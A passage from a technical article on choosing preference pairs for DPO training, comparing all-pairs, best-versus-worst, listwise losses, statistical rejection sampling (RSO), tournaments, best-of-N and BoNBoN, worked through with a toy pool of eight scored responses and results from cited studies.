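| H | −3.50 | −0.83 | −0.03 |

H gets the strongest downward push at first and almost none later. This helps if H is a broken answer, because its influence fades without any filter. With best-versus-worst selection, A and H would form the only pair from this prompt, so the prompt would provide almost no further training signal once the model had learned to prefer A to H.

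The weight shifts toward the seven of the 27 pairs that have a reward margin of 0.4 or less. They carry 26% of the total weight at the start and 64% in the last column. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the labels on these seven pairs are wrong 42% of the time on average. A long run on all pairs therefore ends up putting most of the weight on the noisiest labels, which soft labels would prevent.

### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

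When eight responses have scores, A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so seven differences are enough to determine all 28. If a judge compares the responses without scoring them, a good sorting algorithm can still rank all eight with at most 16 comparisons.

To estimate what the extra pairs are worth, suppose that each response's gradient has a useful part, proportional to its reward, and a random part that is equally large for every response and independent between them. If a pairing rule gives the response with reward $r_k$ a net push of $w_k$, the squared ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

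$$\frac{\left(\sum_k w_k r_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

With eight normally distributed scores at their expected positions, the rules compare like this at the start of training:

| Rule | Pairs | Squared signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One random pair | 1 | 0.64 |
| Best against each of the others | 7 | 2.3 |
| Best versus worst | 1 | 4.1 |
| All pairs | 28 | 5.9 |

All 28 pairs from a pool of eight responses teach the model about as much as nine random pairs from separate pools, or only about one and a half best-versus-worst pairs. Best-versus-worst pairs from 150 prompts would therefore teach it about as much as all the pairs from 100. The number of pairs grows with the square of the pool size, but the amount they teach grows roughly in proportion to it, so the 496 pairs from a pool of 32 teach about as much as 45 random pairs. The calculation overstates the value of best-versus-worst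 pairs if the worst answers are often broken, because broken answers don't lie on the same scale of quality as the rest.

It also leaves out errors in the scores. If the reward model overrates A because of its confident tone, all seven pairs that include A carry the same error. If the seven pairs came from different prompts, at least some of the errors would cancel.

The dependence also matters for batching. If the trainer shuffles the pairs from all prompts together, the model trains on A as the chosen response at seven different steps in each epoch. For memorizing A's wording, that is closer to seven epochs than to one. Putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same batch avoids this, because A then contributes to only one update per epoch. It also takes less compute, because the model processes eight responses instead of the 54 in 27 separate pairs. Dividing each prompt's loss by its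 number of pairs keeps a prompt with 27 pairs from outweighing one with five.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tried adding preference pairs without adding prompts. They trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines. Each pair used Shakespeare's continuation as the chosen response and one of the model's attempts as the rejected response. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original.

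DPO raised chrF from 41.46 to 41.74 when each of 65 sonnets had one rejected attempt. With five rejected attempts per sonnet, or 325 pairs, no DPO checkpoint did better than the fine-tuned model it started from. Feng and Yang attribute this to repeating the same few prompts.

The result is weak evidence against using many pairs. The gain from the 65 pairs was 0.28, which is about the standard deviation between sampling runs of a single model. Training on the larger dataset also took about 41 updates per epoch instead of 9, at the same learning rate, so the problem may have been too much training. The larger dataset also did not contain all pairwise combinations, since each sonnet had one chosen text that appeared in all five of its pairs.

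Another experiment by Feng and Yang gives clearer evidence for the value of variety, though it used ordinary supervised training. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In about 15 minutes of training, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.2, while ten passes over a tenth of them gave 82.3.

### The best response against each of the others

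A trainer can use every response without using every pair by matching the best response with each of the others. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) use this method to teach a model which problem-solving strategy suits a math problem. They prompt the model to solve each of 450 problems in eight ways, such as step by step, backwards from the goal or numerically. A judge model scores each solution between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response in seven pairs, one with each of the other solutions.

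One objection to using all pairs is that most of them don't involve the best strategy. A pair that ranks the second-best strategy above the third trains the model toward the second-best, while another pair trains it away from that strategy and toward the best. Some updates are therefore used to order strategies that the model shouldn't use at all.

This makes sense when only the top choice matters. It is a drawback for general answer quality, because the model should write a good second-best answer more often. The problem also gets worse during training. In the toy pool, once the implicit margins equal the reward margins, the weight is 0.40 on the pair of A and B and 0.05 on the pair of A and H, so training pushes the second-best response down more than eight times as strongly as the worst one.

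Many of the pairs also have small margins. The average is 0.21 in the dataset statistics (0.35 in another passage), and half of the margins on ProofNet, a set of proof problems, are below 0.09.

The training improved strategy selection more than problem solving. Across the base models, the share of problems for which the model selected the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%. On the DeepMath benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 64.2% of the problems before training and 66.1% after training on the best-against-the-rest pairs. Ordinary DPO with right-or-wrong labels reached 65.3%, about one problem fewer out of 150. With a second stage, which compares better and worse solutions that use the same strategy, the model solved 69.8%. These results don't show whether training on seven pairs is better than training on 28.

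Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model learns more efficiently from scores than from comparisons, by a factor of about 24 for eight responses. Their lower bound on the number of comparisons grows like $K^2\log K$ for $K$ responses, which is faster than the number of pairs. But comparing each pair once, without errors, would reveal the complete ranking, so the bound looks too high.

### From easy pairs to hard ones

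Curry-DPO uses several pairs per prompt but trains on them in a fixed order. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge ranks four responses to each prompt, and the best one is the chosen response in all three pairs. The rejected response is the worst of the four in the first stage of training, the third-best in the second stage and the second-best in the last. Pairs are in random order within each stage because ranks can't be used to compare difficulty across prompts. The gap in quality between the best and second-best responses to one prompt may be larger than the gap between the best and worst responses to another.

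Score gaps do allow such a comparison, as long as the judge uses its scale consistently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) sorts pairs by the gap between the two responses' existing ratings, so it needs no further scoring. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) orders pairs of images by how far apart the two images are in the reward model's ranking, again starting with the widest gaps.

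DPO already has an effect similar to a curriculum. When a trainer uses all pairs at once, easy pairs get less weight as the model learns them, so hard pairs account for more of each update. An explicit curriculum makes this shift sharper, which could be harmful at the end. For the toy pool, the last stage of Curry-DPO would train only on A over B. That label is one of the noisiest in the pool, and no easier pair from the same prompt would be left to balance it.

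### Four images per prompt

The most direct comparison of all pairs with selected pairs comes from image generation. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had a model generate four images for each prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a reward model for images. They then ran DPO with the widest-margin pair from each prompt, the narrowest-margin pair, or all six pairs. Training on the widest-margin pairs gave the fastest learning and the best final model. Training on the narrowest-margin pairs gave the worst results, and training on all six pairs gave results in between.

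We would expect that order from the rank weights. With four images, the net pushes are +3, +1, −1 and −3, so using all six pairs still puts three quarters of the push on the best and worst images. The rest goes to the middle two, which may hardly differ. Chen and colleagues give the example of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, where the rank weights push the second image up although it is nearly as bad as the last.

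Their method, Group Preference Optimization, replaces the rank weights with standardized rewards, meaning each reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The four images then get weights of about +1.73, −0.50, −0.59 and −0.64, and the second one moves to the losing side. The link to pairs is simple, because

$$r_i - \bar r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}(r_i - r_j).$$

At the first training step, using standardized rewards therefore amounts to training on every pair, weighted by its reward margin. In the same test with four images, using standardized rewards beat training on all six pairs or on the widest-margin pairs.

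With this method, near-ties in the toy pool such as D and E hardly count any more, but H receives 73% of the total downward push, up from 44% with rank weights. Group Preference Optimization also drops the sigmoid from the DPO loss. The simplified loss is equivalent to the original only at the start of training, although Chen and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Later, the sigmoid would reduce the weight of pairs the model has learned, while the simplified loss keeps weighting them as heavily as before. This may partly explain why their model overfitted quickly and collapsed at a standard learning rate of $10^{-5}$. They ended up using rates of $2 \times 10^{-8}$ to $4 \times 10^{-8}$.

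In a test with 8, 16, 32 and 64 images per prompt, larger groups made training more stable and the final model better. With groups of 32, the share of images in which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew the right number of objects rose from 41.8% to 61.1%. These gains come from the whole method, which includes sampling new images during training, so they are little evidence of the effect of pairing alone.

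No language-model study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare all pairs with one pair per prompt at an equal number of training steps. Khaki and colleagues came closest when they cut their filtered pairs to an average of one per prompt, but that tested the effect of the filter. The experiment would take little compute, since one set of scored pools could supply a random pair, the best-versus-worst pair and all pairs for each prompt, and every run could make the same number of updates. The calculation above suggests that training on all pairs would do modestly better early on, then lose some of that advantage as near-ties come to dominate.

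### Losses for a whole ranking

A listwise loss takes in the whole ranking without splitting it into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of eight responses, then the best of the remaining seven, and so on. If $\hat r_k$ is the implicit reward of the response with rank $k$, the loss is

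$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{N} e^{\hat r_j}} .$$

For two responses, the Plackett-Luce loss is the DPO loss. For eight, the pushes at the start of training are +0.88, +0.73, +0.57, +0.37, +0.12, −0.22, −0.72 and −1.72, from best to worst. The worst response loses all seven choices, and the later choices push it down harder because fewer responses share the downward push. It gets 65% of the total downward push, well above its share when DPO trains on all pairs. Plackett-Luce also needs a ranking without ties, so a trainer would have to break the tie between F and G at random.

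Other listwise losses put more emphasis on the top of the ranking. LiPO, a listwise relative of DPO, uses a weighting scheme from search engines, where the order of the first few results matters most. It weights each pair by how much swapping the two responses would change a ranking score. The weight is the difference in the responses' gains, which depend on their rewards, times the difference in their discounts, such as $1/\log_2(1+k)$ for position $k$. The discount alone makes swapping the first two responses count about 20 times as much as swapping the last two.

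Set-level contrasts ignore the order within groups. The trainer could label A, B and C as good and F, G and H as bad, and train the model to raise the good group's share of the total:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{set}} = -\log\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{good}} e^{\hat r_i}}{\sum_{i\in\text{good}} e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\in\text{bad}} e^{\hat r_j}} .$$

All six responses start with pushes of equal size, and no part of the loss trains the model to prefer A to B. But the loss falls even if only one good response gains implicit reward. The good response with the highest implicit reward gets the largest push of the three, so a small early lead can grow.

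A listwise loss can also use the scores themselves. The trainer converts the eight rewards into shares in proportion to $e^{r}$, does the same with the implicit rewards, and minimizes the cross-entropy between the two sets of shares. The push on each response is its target share minus its current share. For the toy pool, the targets equal the KL-optimal probabilities at $\beta=1$ and every response starts with a 12.5% share, so A gets a push of +0.18, B +0.08 and H −0.11. As with soft labels, the scores have to be on the right scale, but D and E can stay almost equal, and the push on H stops once its share falls to 1.5%.

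## Rejection sampling toward the KL-optimal policy

The rules so far choose pairs from all the responses the model wrote. A trainer can also filter the responses first, keeping good ones more often than bad ones, so that those left resemble samples from the KL-optimal policy. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) proposed a method for this, called RSO, in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*.

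### Why draw pairs from the optimal policy

Training with the DPO loss amounts to estimating the optimal policy $\pi^*$ from preference data. Statisticians normally want samples from the distribution they are estimating, but the responses in a public preference dataset come from a mixture of other models. Responses from the fine-tuned model are closer to $\pi^*$, but that model is only the starting point of training. RSO therefore uses a reward model to approximate $\pi^*$, draws responses from the approximation, and labels the pairs with the reward model.

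The argument is slightly too strong because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the formula for the preference probability holds wherever the two responses came from. With unlimited data and correct assumptions, pairs from any source that covers all the responses would lead to the same policy. The source matters when data is limited or the model can't fit everything. Errors are then smallest where the data is densest, so it makes sense to have dense data on the responses the final policy is likely to generate. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives another reason the source matters. In its simplified model of training, frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient signal.

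A criterion from Han and colleagues' theory can be used to check the argument on the toy pool. It adds up the errors in the estimated rewards, weighted by how much each error would harm the final policy. Suppose the reference model gives all eight responses equal probability, the target is the KL-optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$, and the model learns each response's reward separately. The criterion then has exactly the same value for pairs drawn from the target as for pairs drawn uniformly, if the trainer redraws whenever both responses are the same. Pairs from the target rarely include the poorer responses, and uniform pairs use too many labels on them. Moving the pool only part of the way from uniform to the target, by drawing from the optimum for $\beta = 1$, would need about 27% fewer labels for the same value of the criterion.

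In synthetic tests, Han and colleagues found that drawing pairs from the reference policy worked badly and hardly improved with more labels, while drawing them uniformly worked better. Their reference policy was very uneven and the true rewards were close together, so the optimal policy was probably close to the reference policy. Pairs drawn from the optimal policy might therefore have worked badly too.

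RSO draws its responses once, before training. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) studies samplers that change during training. With exact gradients, uniform sampling gives linear convergence, where each step multiplies the error by a constant factor. The paper's online sampler gives quadratic convergence, where each step roughly squares the error, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.0001. Real training never has exact gradients, but a practical version of the sampler outperformed ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset.

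### The acceptance probability

Statistical rejection sampling turns samples from one distribution into samples from another. Here the reference model proposes a response $y$, and the trainer accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $M$ is the smallest constant that keeps this ratio from exceeding 1 for any response. The chance of proposing $y$ and then accepting it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ times this ratio, or $\pi^*(y\mid x)/M$. Since $M$ is the same for every response, the accepted responses follow $\pi^*$.

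The closed form of the optimal policy makes the ratio easy to compute. It gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{e^{\,r_{\max}/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any response. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z(x)$, the sum that nobody can compute, and leaves

$$P(\text{accept } y) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

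The trainer draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the response if $u$ is below this value. The true $r_{\max}$ is unknown, so RSO uses the highest reward in the pool.

RSO also samples without replacement. After each pass through the pool, it removes the accepted responses, finds the highest reward among those that remain, and makes another pass until it has accepted enough. The best remaining response always has an acceptance probability of $e^0 = 1$, so every pass accepts at least one. The table shows the probabilities for the toy pool.

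| Response | Reward | First pass, $\beta=5$ | First pass, $\beta=0.5$ | First pass, $\beta=0.05$ | Second pass, $\beta=0.5$, without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| B | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.00 | – |
| C | 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 1 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| F and G (each) | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
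| H | −1.0 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Expected number accepted | | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

At $\beta = 0.5$, the first pass accepts A and usually one other response. If it accepts A and B, the highest remaining reward drops from 2.0 to 1.2 for the second pass, and even F has a one-in-four chance of acceptance. RSO almost never accepts H, so it deals with low outliers without a separate filter.

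When $\beta$ is very large, RSO accepts every response, which amounts to plain sampling from the reference model. When $\beta$ is close to zero, each pass accepts only the best remaining response, so selecting four responses yields the top four. Liu and colleagues recommend a small $\beta$ when the reward model is accurate and a larger $\beta$ when it is unreliable.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

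In much of the literature on language models, "rejection sampling" means keeping the best response, or the best few, and discarding the rest. The Llama 2 paper uses the term this way, as does the Anthropic paper that introduced the helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Once the responses have scores, this selection is deterministic, and it corresponds to RSO with $\beta$ near zero. Statistical rejection sampling instead accepts responses at random, with probabilities chosen so that the accepted ones follow a target distribution.

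*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes another variant, rewind-and-repeat, in which the model keeps writing responses until one reaches a fixed reward. If a fraction $w$ of its responses would reach that reward, this takes $1/w$ attempts on average. RS-DPO uses the term "rejection sampling" for a threshold on reward margins.

### Results with T5 models

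Liu and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 on models that are now old and small. The policy was T5-large (770 million parameters), and the reward model was an 11-billion-parameter T5. The reward model compared two responses at a time, and a response's reward was its log-odds of beating a randomly chosen baseline response. The reward model agreed with human labels on 73% of held-out pairs for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and 70% for Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues (HH).

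For each prompt, the fine-tuned policy generated 64 candidates, and RSO at $\beta = 0.5$ selected eight. Liu and colleagues randomly grouped these into four pairs, and the reward model labeled the winner of each. They compared this with training on the human-labeled pairs already in each dataset and with training on four random pairs from eight responses sampled without rejection. The table gives win rates against reference texts for models trained with the DPO loss, as judged by PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. The last two columns repeat the experiment with an 11-billion-parameter policy.

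| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | TL;DR, larger policy | HH, larger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labeled pairs | 67.72 | 24.01 | 85.03 | 52.80 |
| Model's own samples | 69.02 | 39.56 | 85.66 | 66.79 |
| RSO | 71.86 | 40.98 | 86.01 | 70.26 |

RSO had the highest win rate in every column. On HH, however, most of the improvement came from using the model's own samples. With the smaller policy, RSO gained 17.0 points over the existing pairs, 15.6 from using the model's own samples and 1.4 from rejection sampling. On TL;DR, rejection sampling contributed most of the gain (2.8 of 4.1 points), but with the larger policy it added only 0.35 points, which could easily be noise.

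The consistency of the results is better evidence for RSO than any single difference. Liu and colleagues tried three loss functions on both tasks with the smaller policy, and RSO beat plain samples in all six comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.8 points. RSO also beat plain samples when they trained a TL;DR model on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles without using any reference summaries for the new task (39.71% against 38.63% with the DPO loss).

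Human raters found a wider gap. Three raters judged each example. They saw one response from each of the three models, rated each response from 1 to 5, and chose the best.

| Training pairs (DPO loss) | TL;DR, chosen as best | TL;DR, quality | HH, chosen as best | HH, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing human-labeled pairs | 21% | 3.84 | 15% | 3.04 |
| Model's own samples | 10% | 3.74 | 22% | 3.21 |
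| RSO | 48% | 4.02 | 31% | 3.37 |

On TL;DR, the raters preferred the model trained on existing pairs to the one trained on its own plain samples, the opposite of the judge's ranking. The same happened with a second loss function. The existing TL;DR pairs contain summaries from several models, and some of those summaries may have been better than a 770-million-parameter model could write. Rejection sampling more than made up the difference, perhaps because it kept the best of 64 attempts.

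Liu and colleagues also tried $\beta$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on TL;DR, and 0.5 worked best. At $\beta = 0$, RSO keeps the top eight of the 64 candidates. These are all good responses with similar rewards, so the labels are unreliable and no pair contains a clearly bad response. In the toy pool, the labels on pairs among the top four responses would be wrong 36% of the time, compared with 28% for the whole pool. At $\beta = 5$, RSO comes close to plain sampling. They measured win rate with the reward model used for training, so the result is weak evidence about the best $\beta$ for human readers.

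Drawing and ranking the responses took less than 10% of the total training time, because it happened only once, in parallel over all prompts, and the reward model had to output only one token per comparison.

### Tournament pairing

Liu and colleagues asked whether a trainer with 64 candidates should discard 56 of them. One alternative is a tournament, as in SLiC, an earlier preference-tuning method. It compares the responses in random pairs, then pairs the winners for further rounds until one is left. Each comparison becomes a training pair, so $N$ responses give $N-1$ pairs. Stopping after the first round gives $N/2$. The table shows the results on TL;DR with the DPO loss.

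| Responses used | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Win rate, reward model (%) | Win rate, PaLM 2-L (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plain samples | First round | 4 | 88.63 | 68.51 |
| 8 plain samples | Tournament | 7 | 90.69 | 68.57 |
| 64 plain samples | First round | 32 | 88.91 | 68.84 |
| 64 plain samples | Tournament | 63 | 91.14 | 71.08 |
| 8 chosen by RSO | First round | 4 | 92.37 | 71.86 |
| 8 chosen by RSO | Tournament | 7 | 93.35 | 71.69 |

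The first row seems to describe the same model as the 69.02% entry in the earlier table, since its reward-model win rate is identical. If so, variation in the judge's verdicts alone can change the result by half a point.

Training on 32 random pairs per prompt gave about the same result as training on four, but a full tournament among 64 responses improved the result because it shifts the pairs toward better responses. Half of its matches are between random responses, a quarter are between winners of one match, and so on up to the final, in which each response is the best of 32. The tournament therefore moves roughly toward the optimal policy without a $\beta$ to set. It came within 0.8 points of RSO and needed about as many reward model comparisons (63 against 67), but it produced 63 training pairs per prompt, compared with four for RSO.

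Holding a tournament among the responses RSO had chosen raised the win rate by about a point when the reward model was the judge, but lowered it slightly when PaLM 2-L was. The additional pairs seem to have taught the policy more about the reward model's preferences than about good summaries.

A tournament also favors the second-best response less than training on all pairs does. In a random bracket of the eight toy responses, A wins three matches and gets a net push of +3. B wins until it meets A, which gives it 1.43 wins and one loss on average, for a net push of +0.43. That is about a seventh of A's push, compared with 5/7 when training on all pairs.

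### Best-of-N as a different target

A trainer might want to copy the best-of-N distribution instead of the KL-optimal policy. Best-of-N sampling often works well for generating answers directly, but it takes N samples per answer. Training a model to imitate its own best-of-N answers would avoid the extra sampling.

Two formulas describe how well best-of-N can do and how far it moves from the reference model. As before, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response, so that the best of $N$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Its win rate against a plain sample, according to the reward model, is

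$$\int_0^1 u\,N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1},$$

and its KL divergence from the reference model is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The first formula holds because each of the $N+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N chooses from $N$ of them.

| N | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
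| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues prove that both formulas are upper bounds and can be far too high when the model repeats responses. If a prompt has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the KL divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the win rate can't exceed 75%, yet the KL formula grows without limit as $N$ increases. The KL formula is accurate when the model is very unlikely to write the same response twice in $N$ tries, as with most open-ended prompts. For a question such as the capital of France, it was already loose at about 20 samples.

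*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) compares best-of-N with the policy that has the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence. That policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{cu}$, which is the form of the KL-optimal policy with the reward replaced by its percentile $u$. The win rates differed most at $N=2$, by less than one percentage point. Best-of-N is therefore nearly optimal for win rate, but the KL-optimal policy for the raw reward has the highest average reward for its KL divergence.

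Rewind-and-repeat has a slightly lower win rate than best-of-N at equal KL divergence, but it needs fewer samples. If it accepts the top fraction $w$ of responses, its KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and its win rate is $1-w/2$. Accepting only the top eighth takes eight attempts on average and gives a win rate of 93.8% at a KL divergence of 2.08. Best-of-N needs about 21 samples to reach that divergence, where its win rate is 95.4%. With eight samples, its win rate is 88.9%.

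The toy pool shows the difference between using ranks and using scores. Suppose the reference model can write only these eight responses, each with equal probability. Best-of-4 and the KL-optimal policy at $\beta = 0.5$ then have nearly the same KL divergence (0.62 and 0.63).

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F and G (each) | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 41% | 27% | 16% | 9% | 4% | 1% | 0.02% |
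| KL-optimal, $\beta=0.5$ | 50% | 22% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 0.1% |

The average reward is 1.59 for best-of-4 and 1.62 for the KL-optimal policy, so the two would be hard to tell apart in practice. But if B's score rose from 1.6 to 1.99, best-of-4 would not change, because it uses only the ranks of the scores, while the KL-optimal policy would produce B almost as often as A. Using only ranks is safer when the scale of the scores is unreliable, but it discards useful information when the scale is meaningful.

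*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a formula for the $\beta$ at which the KL-optimal policy approximately matches best-of-N. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the rewards, it is

$$\beta^*(N) \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\log N}-\dfrac{\log\log N+\log 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\log N}}}.$$

The approximation relies on strong assumptions and is rough for small pools. For rewards as spread out as the toy scores, it gives a $\beta$ of 0.68 for eight samples and 0.38 for 64, so drawing eight times as many samples makes the selection less than twice as strict in terms of $\beta$.

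### BoNBoN and the case for the worst response

Gui and colleagues next trained a model to imitate best-of-N. Supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, the obvious method, barely improved on the reference model in their experiments, although in theory it produces exactly the best-of-N policy. Liu and colleagues found a similar result on TL;DR, where fine-tuning on the best candidate gave a win rate of 53.77%, compared with 67.72% for DPO on the existing pairs.

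Adding the worst response makes better use of the data. Under the best-of-N policy, the log-probability ratio to the reference model is $\log N + (N-1)\log u$. For the best response in a pool of $N$, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, and for the worst it is $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$. The average gap between the two log-ratios is therefore

$$(N-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1}\right).$$

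For eight responses, this gap equals 18.15. Gui and colleagues train the model to reach it with a squared loss taken from IPO, a relative of DPO. Unlike the DPO loss on sorted labels, this loss stops widening the gap once it reaches the target. Their method, BoNBoN, combines the squared loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. The fine-tuning is necessary because the model can also widen the gap by making both responses less likely, which tends to shift probability to very long responses.

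The calculation gives a principled reason for pairing the best response with the worst, but it holds only on average. The squared loss pushes every pair toward a gap of 18.15, but under the best-of-8 policy the gap varies from pair to pair. It would be 15.4 for responses at the 90th and 10th percentiles, and 31.9 for responses at the 95th and 1st. The trained model can therefore only approximate best-of-8, and the fit is worst for pools with the most extreme responses.

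Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with TL;DR posts and single-turn HH dialogues. At similar KL divergences and response lengths, it had much higher win rates than DPO or IPO, including when those methods were trained on the same pairs of best and worst responses out of eight. They treated the scores of one public reward model as the truth, both for choosing pairs and measuring win rates, so the experiment doesn't show how BoNBoN performs when the reward model is inaccurate.

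### Small pools and imperfect rewards

Liu and colleagues' proof that RSO samples from the optimal policy assumes an unlimited number of candidates. Suppose instead that there are 64, drawn from a policy whose rewards follow a normal distribution. The KL-optimal policy's rewards then follow the same distribution, shifted up by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The toy pool's standard deviation of 0.84 and $\beta = 0.5$ give a shift of 1.41 points, or 1.68 standard deviations. The best of 64 candidates is on average 2.35 standard deviations above the original mean, so about a quarter of the optimal policy's responses would score higher than every candidate in a typical pool.

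The effective sample size after reweighting is $N e^{-(\sigma/\beta)^2} \approx 3.8$, so the 64 candidates carry about as much information about the optimal policy as four independent samples from it. RSO still takes eight from each pool. The first pass would accept about five on average, and later passes would fill the other places from the rejected candidates. The chosen responses therefore have lower rewards on average than samples from the optimal policy, and their rewards are closer together.

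As $\beta$ decreases, the target quickly becomes impractical to match. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the shift would be 8.4 standard deviations, and the formula from *Sample, Don't Search* implies that matching it would require a pool of more than $10^{16}$ responses. RSO with a small $\beta$ and a pool of 64 just keeps the top few responses.

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by using two separate values, 0.5 for accepting responses and 0.05 in the loss. This departs from their own theory, which calls for sampling from the policy that minimizes the loss. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, that would be the KL-optimal policy for $\beta = 0.05$. On the toy pool, it would write A about 3,000 times as often as B, while the accepted responses come from a policy that writes A only about twice as often. RSO thus trains on pairs from a policy between the reference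 model and the one that minimizes the loss. The calculation with Han and colleagues' criterion suggests that this may still be a good policy to sample from.

Scoring errors add to the difficulty, because the trainer accepts responses partly for their errors. Suppose each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, on top of a true spread of 0.84. At $\beta = 0.5$ and with unlimited candidates, the accepted responses would be overrated by an average of $0.5^2/0.5 = 0.5$ points. Their true quality would still rise by 1.41 points, but the policy's KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.91 instead of 1.41, an increase due entirely to scoring errors. With a finite pool, true quality would also suffer, because overrated responses would displace better ones.

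Recomputing $r_{\max}$ limits how much one wrong score affects the other responses. If the reward model mistakenly gave A a score of 5.0, B's acceptance probability in the first pass would fall from 0.45 to 0.001. RSO would accept A, remove it, and then accept B with certainty in the second pass. But A would still be in the training data, and the reward model would label it the winner of any pair it was in. RSO uses the reward model to select the responses and then to rank them, so an error such as a bias toward a confident tone affects both steps.

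### Ada-RS: accepting pairs by their reward gap

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, apply the acceptance formula to pairs. They wanted to teach a shopping assistant to reason at length only when a request needs it. Each response earns 1 point if it calls the right tool with the right arguments, minus a penalty for every sentence of reasoning. The penalty is larger when the model solves the request more often, so long reasoning costs most on easy requests. For each request, a model writes three responses with reasoning switched on and three with it off. With $\Delta$ for a pair's reward gap, the trainer keeps each of the 15 pairs with probability

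$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta-\Delta_{\max}}{\beta_{\text{rs}}}\right).$$

The printed formula subtracts the second response's reward from the first's, so the gap would be negative whenever the second response is better. Since the responses with reasoning come first, this would remove most of the pairs that favor answering without reasoning. The trained model did learn to skip reasoning, so Ge and colleagues probably used the absolute value of the gap.

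Ada-RS uses a formula similar to RSO's but selects very different data, because it amounts to a softer version of best-versus-worst selection. It accepts a pair with probability proportional to $e^{r_w/\beta_{\text{rs}}}$ times $e^{-r_l/\beta_{\text{rs}}}$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. This tilts the chosen response toward the KL-optimal policy and the rejected response equally strongly in the opposite direction. On the toy pool at $\beta_{\text{rs}} = 0.5$, Ada-RS would accept A with H every time, B with H 45% of the time and C with H 20% of the time. H would be the rejected response in about 88% of the accepted pairs, although RSO would almost never keep it.

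Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on synthetic shopping conversations and tested it on 2,510 tool calls. The table shows the DPO results for different values of $\beta_{\text{rs}}$.

| $\beta_{\text{rs}}$ | Pairs kept | Correct tool calls | Average output (tokens) | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.10% | 237 | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.26% | 233 | 50.5% |
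| 0.1 | 43% | 89.24% | 88 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.68% | 85 | 17.0% |
| Near 0 | 10% | 90.04% | 87 | 13.0% |

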